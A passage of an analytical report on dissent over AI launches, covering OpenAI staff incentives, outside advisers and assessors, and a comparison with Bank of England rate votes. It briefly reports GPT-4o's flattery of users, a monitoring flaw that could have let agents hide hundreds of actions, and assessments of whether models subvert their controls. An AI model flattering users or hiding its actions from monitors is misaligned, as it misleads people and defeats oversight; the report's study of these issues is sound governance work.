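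Even so, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that internal review can stop a launch. On 18 November, OpenAI also said that its new process, which requires more evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, would slow later releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### What an employee stands to lose

AI developers often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An employee who leaves normally forfeits the unvested shares. A reviewer with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million if dismissed after one year. If an objection raises the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points, its expected cost to that reviewer is $30,000.

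Shares also tie the reviewer's wealth to the company's value, but this deters a single objection much less than the prospect of losing shares the reviewer has yet to earn. Suppose the objection has a one in ten chance of stopping the launch, and stopping it would cut the company's value by 1%. The reviewer's expected loss is $2,000. If the launch also carries a 5% risk of a disaster that would halve the company's value, the objection saves the reviewer an expected $5,000. With these invented numbers, a reviewer who thought only as a shareholder would object, while one who also feared dismissal would keep quiet.

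The sums at stake may be large. OpenAI completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. Employees of private companies often depend on buybacks to turn shares into cash. Those who have sold many of their shares have less to lose by annoying their managers, while the prospect of a listing gives the others a reason to stay on good terms.

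Some people speak up even when doing so could cost them money. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. Because he no longer worked there, the company had no promotion or unvested grant to withhold from him.

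In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Under the old terms, the reviewer in the example could have risked losing the whole $2 million on leaving.

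Such terms restrict criticism after someone leaves, so they apply most directly to public statements. They can also weaken objections inside the company, because a manager has less reason to take a reviewer's threat to resign seriously if the reviewer could not criticize the company afterward.

There is less evidence about promotions. No published figures compare the careers of employees who objected to launches with those of employees who did not. The break-reminder episode suggests that some safety researchers worry about how often they can press a product team before it stops listening. Objecting can also be unpleasant in ways unrelated to pay. An OpenAI employee testified at the trial that Musk, a co-founder of the company, had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety.

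How an objection turns out probably depends a lot on whether the objector's own boss agrees. Jain publicly defended withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, so researchers in Jain's part of the company who had raised concerns agreed with their own management. Beiermeister, by contrast, opposed a product that the chief executive had already announced.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Some employees may worry more about their team than about their own pay. A team that often delays products can lose staff or computing time, or be disbanded, and a member who knows this may object only in the worst cases.

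In a disputed August 2026 report, the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, relayed the report, including the company's explanation that it was streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted in an update that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. At that time, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

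Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. They disagree about whether what remains amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks together, which could weaken dissent if a danger becomes clear only when someone compares the biological and cyber results. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain can do this. If so, whether a combined objection goes further depends heavily on one executive having the time and will to pursue it.

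Even if the Financial Times was right, the episode is weak evidence of retaliation. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and no public account ties the change to an objection by the team. ETV Bharat, citing the newspaper, reports that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam had recently left the company. But the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer had also left or were leaving, so the turnover was not limited to safety staff.

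Employees may still respond to how a reorganisation looks. OpenAI had already broken up two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. A reviewer who sees a third team rearranged soon after a serious safety incident could conclude that safety teams are expendable, even if managers had ordinary reasons each time. Hiring can instead suggest that the company values safety work. In February 2026 OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight".

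### How the cases became public

Suppose employees at AI developers make 200 objections to launches in a year, and four of them end in the objector's dismissal. If journalists report half of the dismissals and about 1% of the other cases, readers will see two dismissals and about two other cases. They would think that half of all objectors lose their jobs, when the true share is 2%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a dismissal is surely much more likely to make the news than a quiet compromise.

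All of the OpenAI cases became public through some such filter. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, so the company had to explain itself. Beiermeister's objection became news along with her dismissal. Murati's account surfaced in a trial where, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI confirmed that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at a time when it was useful to appear cautious. A tester whose doubts led a product team to quietly fix a model in an afternoon would not appear among these cases.

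The cases also don't show that OpenAI treats objectors worse than its rivals do, since no comparable lawsuit has made those companies' executives testify under oath about launch reviews. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, conceded under cross-examination at the trial that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

In 2025, GPT-4o's testers had an impression that the company's metrics contradicted, and the launch went ahead, whereas the GPT-6.1 Astra launch stopped in 2026 after researchers objected with test results. This suggests that employees may prevail when they can bring a measurement. But between the two cases OpenAI had also changed its review rules and been through a summer of security incidents, and either could have made it more cautious. A launch stopped because testers were uneasy, despite good scores everywhere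 else, would be better evidence that the company now listens to them. OpenAI promised in 2025 to block launches in that situation, but it does not appear to have reported doing so.

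## When outside directors, advisers and assessors objected

Outsiders usually have other jobs, so they risk less by objecting to a launch than employees would. The documented cases suggest that outsiders do object, but that they often hear of a plan late and have little influence over what happens next.

### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers in October 2025 to help it define healthy use of AI. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company promised to consult the members regularly but said it remained responsible for its own decisions. As of June 2026, the announcement listed six members, four of them professors, and all six had made their careers outside OpenAI.

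Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced adult mode, the feature that Ryan Beiermeister had opposed from inside the company. Altman had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite its concerns.

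The members therefore had little reason to think they could stop the launch. This may have made it easier to agree on an objection, since nobody had to worry about wrongly blocking a good product. Apparently it didn't persuade any of them that objecting was pointless. Objecting together also gave them some protection, because OpenAI could hardly drop one member for a view they all held.

OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely, in early March according to The Decoder or in February according to da Costa. It said it wanted to focus on other products first, and also cited internal concerns and technical problems. The council may have contributed to those concerns, but employees had raised similar ones, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content.

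OpenAI had about 100 million underage users a week, so the age-checking software's 12% error rate would have let roughly 12 million of them into erotic chats. That was probably reason enough for a delay. When OpenAI postponed adult mode, it made clear that the feature was still coming. A launch soon after the software improved would suggest that the council had very little effect.

The public learned of the council's opposition from the Journal. Neither the council nor OpenAI appears to have published a record of the meeting, and it isn't clear whether the members held a formal vote or simply all spoke against the plan.

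### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside AI ethics board that was more willing to disagree in public. Early on, in 2019, the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to for the time being.

In 2022 Axon consulted its AI ethics board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and in early June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board about this much larger plan. Within about a week, board members had criticised the announcement publicly, nine of them had resigned, and Axon had paused the project.

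Nine people resigned, but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one person who resigned had not opposed it. That person may have accepted a limited police trial but not drones in schools, or may have objected mainly to Axon bypassing its advisers. A vote count alone would not have shown either objection.

Axon paused the plan after the members went public, whereas their private vote had not stopped it from announcing a bigger version of the same idea. Axon might have backed down even without the resignations, because many other people were also appalled by the plan. Advisers can threaten to resign repeatedly, but these resignations effectively ended the board, so its members could not use that threat again.

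Axon and OpenAI each chose their own advisers, and most or all of those advisers opposed a plan that the chief executive favoured. This suggests that companies sometimes appoint people who will disagree with them. A company that wants a council to give it credibility has to invite people with reputations of their own, and some of them will use those reputations to object. However, quieter councils attract less press, so these two are probably not typical.

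Google's external AI council of 2019 never reviewed anything, so it offers no evidence either way. Google closed it about a week after announcing it, following protests over its membership.

### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

Outside directors can do more than advise. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive by majority vote. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors.

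The outsiders could not form a majority alone, so they needed Sutskever's vote. On 17 November he and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024.

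The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone stay and work for his replacement. Many employees were loyal to him, and the board had given them almost no explanation. Employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The outside directors held no shares, so they were free to ignore the company's valuation, but they were also asking employees to risk a financial loss that they didn't face themselves.

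The directors were voting on whether to dismiss Altman, not on whether to launch a product. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. These accounts are compatible, since directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them about safety without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

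If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's outside directors could not have objected to the launch of ChatGPT, the company's most important, because they did not know about it beforehand.

Later directors may have learned from 2023 that they can lose their seats for dismissing a chief executive, although D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his. He later joined the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, a much milder step than dismissing the chief executive.

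### When insiders and outsiders review the same work

The cases of the council, Axon's board and the OpenAI directors cannot show whether outsiders object more than insiders would have, because no comparable group of employees judged the same question. Anthropic made a fairer comparison possible in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts to control them, and two reviews of it. The company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote one review, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote the other.

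Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Both reviewers broadly accepted that conclusion but criticised parts of the argument for it, so whether they dissented depends on whether criticism of the reasoning counts as dissent. The outsider does not look much bolder than the insider here, though a single pair of reviews can't establish a rate of dissent.

The insiders in this case were unusual, though. A stress-testing team's job is to find faults in its colleagues' safety arguments, so its members may earn credit for objections that would annoy the manager of a product team. We therefore can't infer much from Anthropic's result about how an ordinary employee would compare with METR. The result does suggest that a reviewer's job description may matter as much as who employs them.

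In early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers tell an assessor who found little to object to from one whose objections a company removed. Working with four developers at once also makes an assessor less dependent on any one of them.

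Outsiders had a more measurable effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company released in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify these models, so OpenAI could not withdraw them if they proved dangerous. Before the release, it trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. METR and other outside experts reviewed the method.

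According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. It acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent (75%) and two of the other 10 (20%). Ease alone therefore doesn't explain OpenAI's choices, unless the urgent recommendations were also the easier ones.

This is OpenAI's own count. It combines METR's suggestions with other people's, and it gives a request for clearer wording the same weight as a request for a new experiment. Even so, it is better evidence of influence than a postponed product, because it connects particular comments to particular changes. The reviewers commented while the draft could still be revised, and they asked for better testing rather than for the launch to be cancelled. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect it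 against blind spots. The gpt-oss review supports that claim where testing methods are concerned, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the reviewers had opposed the release.

### What assessors could tell the public

An assessor may object to a company without being free to tell anyone else. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside evaluators could publish findings from independent tests of a released model, but that results from testing before release were confidential or needed the company's approval. OpenAI also said it had the final say on what went into its system cards. A system card with no outside objection could therefore mean that nobody had objected, or that OpenAI had left the objection out.

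In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose the redactions.

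OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The exercise seems to have given the two researchers good information and real influence over the company's security, but little freedom to show the public what they had found.

A lack of time can limit an assessor as much as confidentiality can. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the attack on Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident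 or missing key details. An assessor in that position might miss grounds for an objection that an employee with a few free weeks would find.

### The embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme in which four organisations would work with the company's internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. OpenAI also had another reason to welcome outside scrutiny, because California had recently sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control.

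The table gives the main terms that OpenAI, the assessors and the press have described.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems; works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings |
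| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment of monitoring is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment; cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed on interviews. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story.

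Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team had skipped a safety test, Apollo could check the records it has access to and publish the finding if they proved it. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said.

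These rules affect dissent among employees as well as assessors. To talk to an assessor, an engineer who fears punishment for speaking up would have to be on OpenAI's approved list or accept that the company would hear about the conversation. The people with the most awkward information may therefore be the least likely to share it. There is a case for some control, because an assessor could otherwise publish office rumours as findings. But Apollo could check a rumour without first telling management who passed it on.

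OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but has agreed not to do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce, since the best evidence of a fault in an unreleased model is likely to be a transcript or piece of code that is confidential anyway. The more useful protection is Apollo's right to explain publicly how redactions and other limits affected its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood did not have that right in the summer.

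Transluce has a similar right to report how restrictions affected its conclusions, and will also list its requests for more access and whether OpenAI granted them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a further arrangement that could matter more for launches. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those on models it cannot discuss publicly. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

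The committee has no known safety staff of its own, so a full outside report could give its members something to compare with management's briefing. If Transluce told the committee before a launch that a test was inadequate, its dissent would be on record even if the public never saw it. The dissent would also reach people who could act on it, which the well-being council's objection may not have done.

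None of the four pilots is a review of a particular launch, however. Transluce was not due to start until December, so it could not object under this agreement to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the day after announcing the programme. As thezvi points out, none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The closest to such a check is a second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, which should include information on how test results are used in release decisions.

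### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Critics said the November terms fell far short of this. The most convincing evidence probably comes from Transluce, which had good reason to be polite about its new partner but still wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

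Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none of them could read the company's Slack messages. She argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. Slack messages could be just as useful, because employees may mention a doubt to colleagues there long before they put it in a formal document.

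METR received less than it asked for in October, when it proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors could examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its tone against other accounts, but those accounts largely agree with it about the terms.

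The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn also objected. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

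Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw some of these dealings firsthand. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees on Apollo's approved list will know about them when they decide how frankly to answer a question.

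OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

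OpenAI has a legitimate worry about secrecy, because an embedded assessor might later work for a rival. CNA carried a Reuters report that AI companies fear losing proprietary information this way. But METR and Redwood had already worked with OpenAI's code on company devices that never left the building, so at least some of the risk is manageable. Slack access is harder to manage because Slack also contains personal and legal messages. OpenAI could reasonably exclude those and still let assessors search the channels where staff discuss safety tests. For now, the November terms do not meet Altman's promise, though they give outsiders more access than most have had before.

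### Why assessors might hold back

OpenAI chose all four organisations, and it must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen these employees for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a developer could stretch "conflict of interest" to exclude a frequent critic, and so limit dissent without putting pressure on its assessors.

The assessors also want future work with developers. Transluce is not taking payment, which removes the most obvious financial incentive, but it hopes for broader access in 2027 and plans to place its evaluators inside other developers. METR still has to negotiate an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring while it carries out the first assessment. An assessor in either position could be tempted to soften a criticism to protect the next project, perhaps reasoning that it will learn more by staying on good terms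 with the developer.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is even closer. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire might also welcome another offer.

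Reputation can push assessors the other way. An organisation that approves everything will lose the trust of governments and other researchers, and its approval will then be worth little to developers. METR has so far criticised OpenAI without losing access. It helped publish an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack in August and reported holes in the company's monitoring in October, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with it in November.

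METR is well known, and OpenAI was under heavy political pressure that autumn, so dropping METR would have looked very bad. In a quieter year, a developer might never again contact a small group that had annoyed it, and nobody outside would notice. OpenAI's new protocols include rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. These rules can reduce the temptation for individuals who hope to be hired, but they don't address the temptation for an organisation that wants to be invited back.

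## Insiders and outsiders on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the UK's main interest rate by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. Five of the nine members are Bank executives and four come from outside. All nine receive the same staff briefings on monetary policy and attend the whole of every meeting (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014, *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*). Unequal access to information is therefore much less likely to explain differences between insiders' and outsiders' votes than it would be at an AI developer, where outsiders usually see less than employees and often see it later.

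The internal seats now belong to the governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist. In the years that most studies cover, there were two deputies, and the executive director for markets held the fifth seat. The Crown appoints the governor and deputies for five years. In the years studied, the governor chose the chief economist and the markets director for three years after consulting the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, who in practice had little say. The Chancellor chooses the external members, also for three years, and a parliamentary committee must approve them. All the terms are renewable. External members therefore do not need the goodwill of the Bank's management to get another term, whereas advisers to OpenAI need the company's.

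Dissent means something slightly different here. A member of the rate committee dissents by voting for a higher or lower rate than the one the majority chooses.

### The first ten years

Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, counted 1,057 votes at 121 meetings between June 1997 and May 2007. Internal members dissented in 51 of their 591 votes (8.6%) and external members in 102 of 466 (21.9%). If every vote were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

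According to the paper's literature review, Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2003 that internal members dissented more often. This is probably a slip. *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2009), a later study of the voting record, found that outsiders dissented more.

The averages hide large differences between people. The table gives Harris and Spencer's counts for every member with at least 30 votes.

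| Internal member | Dissents | External member | Dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Large | 9 of 40 (23%) | Willem Buiter | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Paul Tucker | 7 of 60 (12%) | Sushil Wadhwani | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Mervyn King | 13 of 121 (11%) | DeAnne Julius | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| Rachel Lomax | 4 of 47 (9%) | Christopher Allsopp | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| Ian Plenderleith | 5 of 61 (8%) | Stephen Nickell | 17 of 73 (23%) |
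| David Clementi | 4 of 61 (7%) | Marian Bell | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| Charles Bean | 4 of 81 (5%) | Charles Goodhart | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Eddie George | 0 of 74 (0%) | Kate Barker | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| | | Richard Lambert | 0 of 34 (0%) |

Barker's total appears to be 12 votes short, which would explain why the paper's individual counts for external members add up to 454 instead of 466.

Large, a deputy governor, dissented far more often than Lambert, an external member who never did, so the type of seat is a poor predictor of how an individual will vote. External members still dissented more on average, and a few frequent dissenters do not account for the gap. Averaging individual dissent rates, so that each member counts once, gives about 8% for the 11 internal members and 25% for the 14 external ones.

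George never dissented because, as governor, he chaired the meetings and proposed an interest rate that he expected a majority to support. Leaving him out raises the internal members' dissent rate only to 9.9%. His successor, King, once lost a vote, in August 2005, when he heard that most members favoured a proposal, put it to the committee and then voted against it.

### What the gap could mean

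Career pressure may be one reason insiders dissent less than outsiders. Spencer (2006) argued in *The Dissent Voting Behaviour of Bank of England MPC Members* that insiders may have to work with one another long after they leave the committee, so they have more reason than outsiders to stay on good terms. However, King, an insider, was promoted to governor after casting more dissenting votes for higher rates than anyone else, though one promotion cannot show that dissent is harmless to a career.

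Harris and Spencer tested whether members' earlier careers explained their votes. They used an ordered probit, a statistical model, to estimate how likely a member was to dissent for a lower rate, agree with the majority, or dissent for a higher rate. The model included each member's years in universities, the Bank, finance, government, industry and non-governmental organisations, relative to the committee's average. Members with more time at the Bank, in government or in industry were more likely to dissent for higher rates, and those with more time in non-governmental organisations were more likely to dissent for lower ones. These effects were negligible, and several were the opposite of what Harris and Spencer had predicted. They dropped a variable for reappointment because it had no significant effect.

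They then gave each member a separate term in the model to capture lasting differences in outlook. These terms differed significantly from one another, so Harris and Spencer called the internal–external division too simple. Harris, Levine and Spencer (2011) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *A decade of dissent*.

Even so, the type of seat seems to matter more than previous employment. Hansen and colleagues list which members had worked at the Bank before joining the committee. Combining their list with Harris and Spencer's counts shows that internal members recruited from elsewhere dissented about as rarely as those with an earlier career at the Bank, in 26 of 273 votes (9.5%) compared with 25 of 318 (7.9%). External members who had never worked there dissented in 23% of votes. Goodhart, the only external member who had worked at the Bank before, dissented in three of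 36 votes. He is the nearest equivalent to Paul Christiano at OpenAI, but one person's record is weak evidence.

Part of the gap may come from insiders holding five of the nine seats. Suppose that at ten meetings all five insiders want one rate and all four outsiders want another. The minutes will record 40 dissents by outsiders and none by insiders, even though each group disagreed with the other equally. If outsiders held five seats and insiders four, all 40 dissents would come from insiders. Harris and Spencer (2009), in *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members*, report that insiders were more likely to vote as a bloc and more often on the winning side, and argue that the arrangement favours the insiders' choices. A study of launch votes can avoid this problem by counting votes against the launch, whichever side wins.

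The two groups also tended to dissent in opposite directions, with about 72% of external dissents for lower rates and 80% of internal dissents for higher ones. Outsiders may therefore have dissented more because their views about the economy were further from the majority's, not because they were braver. It is unclear whether insiders and outsiders also responded differently to the same forecasts. Harris and Spencer's 2009 study found that they did, but Besley, Meads and Surico, in *Insiders versus outsiders in monetary policy making*, found no significant differences in how members responded to forecasts of inflation and output.

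Some external members distrusted the people who wrote the committee's shared briefings. Wadhwani complained in 2002 that a biased forecast was keeping rates too high. David Blanchflower, another external member, later claimed that King controlled the hiring and firing of the forecasters and that they had to produce results consistent with his views. Both men often lost votes, so they had a motive to blame the forecasts. But the same suspicion could arise on any launch board whose briefing papers come from the team that wants to launch.

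Gerlach-Kristen found that outsiders' dissents also helped forecast later changes in the interest rate, while insiders' dissents did not. Her explanation is that outsiders were more averse to recessions and less certain about the right rate. An AI developer with good records could similarly check whether objections to a launch predicted later rollbacks or emergency fixes.

### How members change with time

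Members vote differently as they gain experience. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, compared each member's votes in their first 18 meetings with their later votes, using data up to March 2009 and allowing for conditions at each meeting. After their first 18 meetings, members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher of the two rates under discussion and 16 points more likely to dissent.

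Hansen and McMahon explain the change by signalling. Inflation is easier to control when the public expects it to be low, so a new member can help by voting for high rates to appear tough on inflation. Members have less need to do this once they have a reputation. The theory also predicts that members who care more about output and jobs will signal toughness more strongly at first and relax more later, and the votes fit that prediction. Learning seems a less likely explanation, because the estimated accuracy of members' judgement hardly changed with experience.

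Career ambitions did not seem to be the main cause of the shift. It appeared among members with different previous and later careers, and members' likelihood of voting for high rates did not change near the end of a term. Internal members who were more inclined to favour higher rates were, if anything, more likely to win a second term, so the wish for reappointment is unlikely to explain a move towards lower rates.

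The rise in dissent could also have a simpler explanation, which is that newcomers keep quiet until they know their colleagues. Hansen and McMahon doubt that this was the main driver because the committee has no strong custom of agreeing with its chair, though they accept that it may have played some part. The raw counts in *The Dynamic Voting Patterns of the Bank of England's MPC* (Berk, 2010) give this explanation some support. Internal members dissented little at first and more as time passed, while external members dissented about a quarter of the time in every year of their service. At an AI developer, launch reviewers whose votes are secret have no public to impress, so this kind of signalling would not occur, but new reviewers could easily show the same caution as new committee members.

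A political accident allows a more direct test of career incentives. In January 2000 Buiter published a letter to the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, arguing that external members should serve only one term. Whether or not the letter persuaded him, Brown reappointed none of the original external members, and no external member was reappointed until February 2003. Between those dates, new external members had little reason to vote with a second term in mind.

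Hansen and McMahon (2010), in *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, used a survey of City of London institutions to measure what the market expected before each meeting. New external members went against the market's view more when a second term was possible than when reappointment was unlikely. New internal members showed no such difference. Hansen and McMahon suggest that outsiders who wanted another term exaggerated their independence because the government had hired them to bring a fresh view.

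Career concerns may therefore have encouraged disagreement here, because of what the person deciding on renewal wanted to see. But the evidence is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the change among new external members just includes zero. The 2010 paper also estimated that external members had more private insight than internal ones, but Hansen and colleagues found the opposite in 2014 using a different method.

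### When senior insiders lost the vote

Insiders' willingness to dissent has varied a great deal under broadly the same arrangement. Kristin Forbes, who served as an external member, found that about 10% of votes in the committee's first 16 years went against the majority, and that insiders cast a third of those, according to New Statesman. From 2014 onwards only 3% of votes went against the majority, and at the time of her analysis no insider had dissented since 2013. Interest rates barely moved in those years, so members may have had less to disagree about. Someone who looked only at that period might have concluded that insiders never dissent.

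In August 2025, the committee's first vote split four for a quarter-point cut, four for no change and one, the external member Alan Taylor, for a half-point cut. The committee then held a second vote for the first time in its history and chose the quarter-point cut by five to four, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England cuts rates amid deep split on inflation risks* (2025). The losing side included Huw Pill, the chief economist, and Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor for monetary policy. The holders of those two posts had not both lost a vote since 2007, according to Central Banking's *Britain’s ‘knife-edged’ economy is dividing BoE rate-setters*. Taylor ended up in the majority, so a count of final votes would not show that he had wanted a larger cut.

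In November 2025 the committee kept the rate at 4%, again by five to four. Two other deputy governors, Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden, voted for a cut with Taylor and Swati Dhingra, another external member. Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* reports that the Bank published each member's reasons by name for the first time after that meeting. The same four voted for a cut in February 2026 and lost again (Schomberg, Milliken and Bruce, 2026). In July 2026 the committee held the rate at 3.75% by six to three, with Pill and two external members, Megan Greene and Catherine Mann, voting for a rise (Babypips, 2026).

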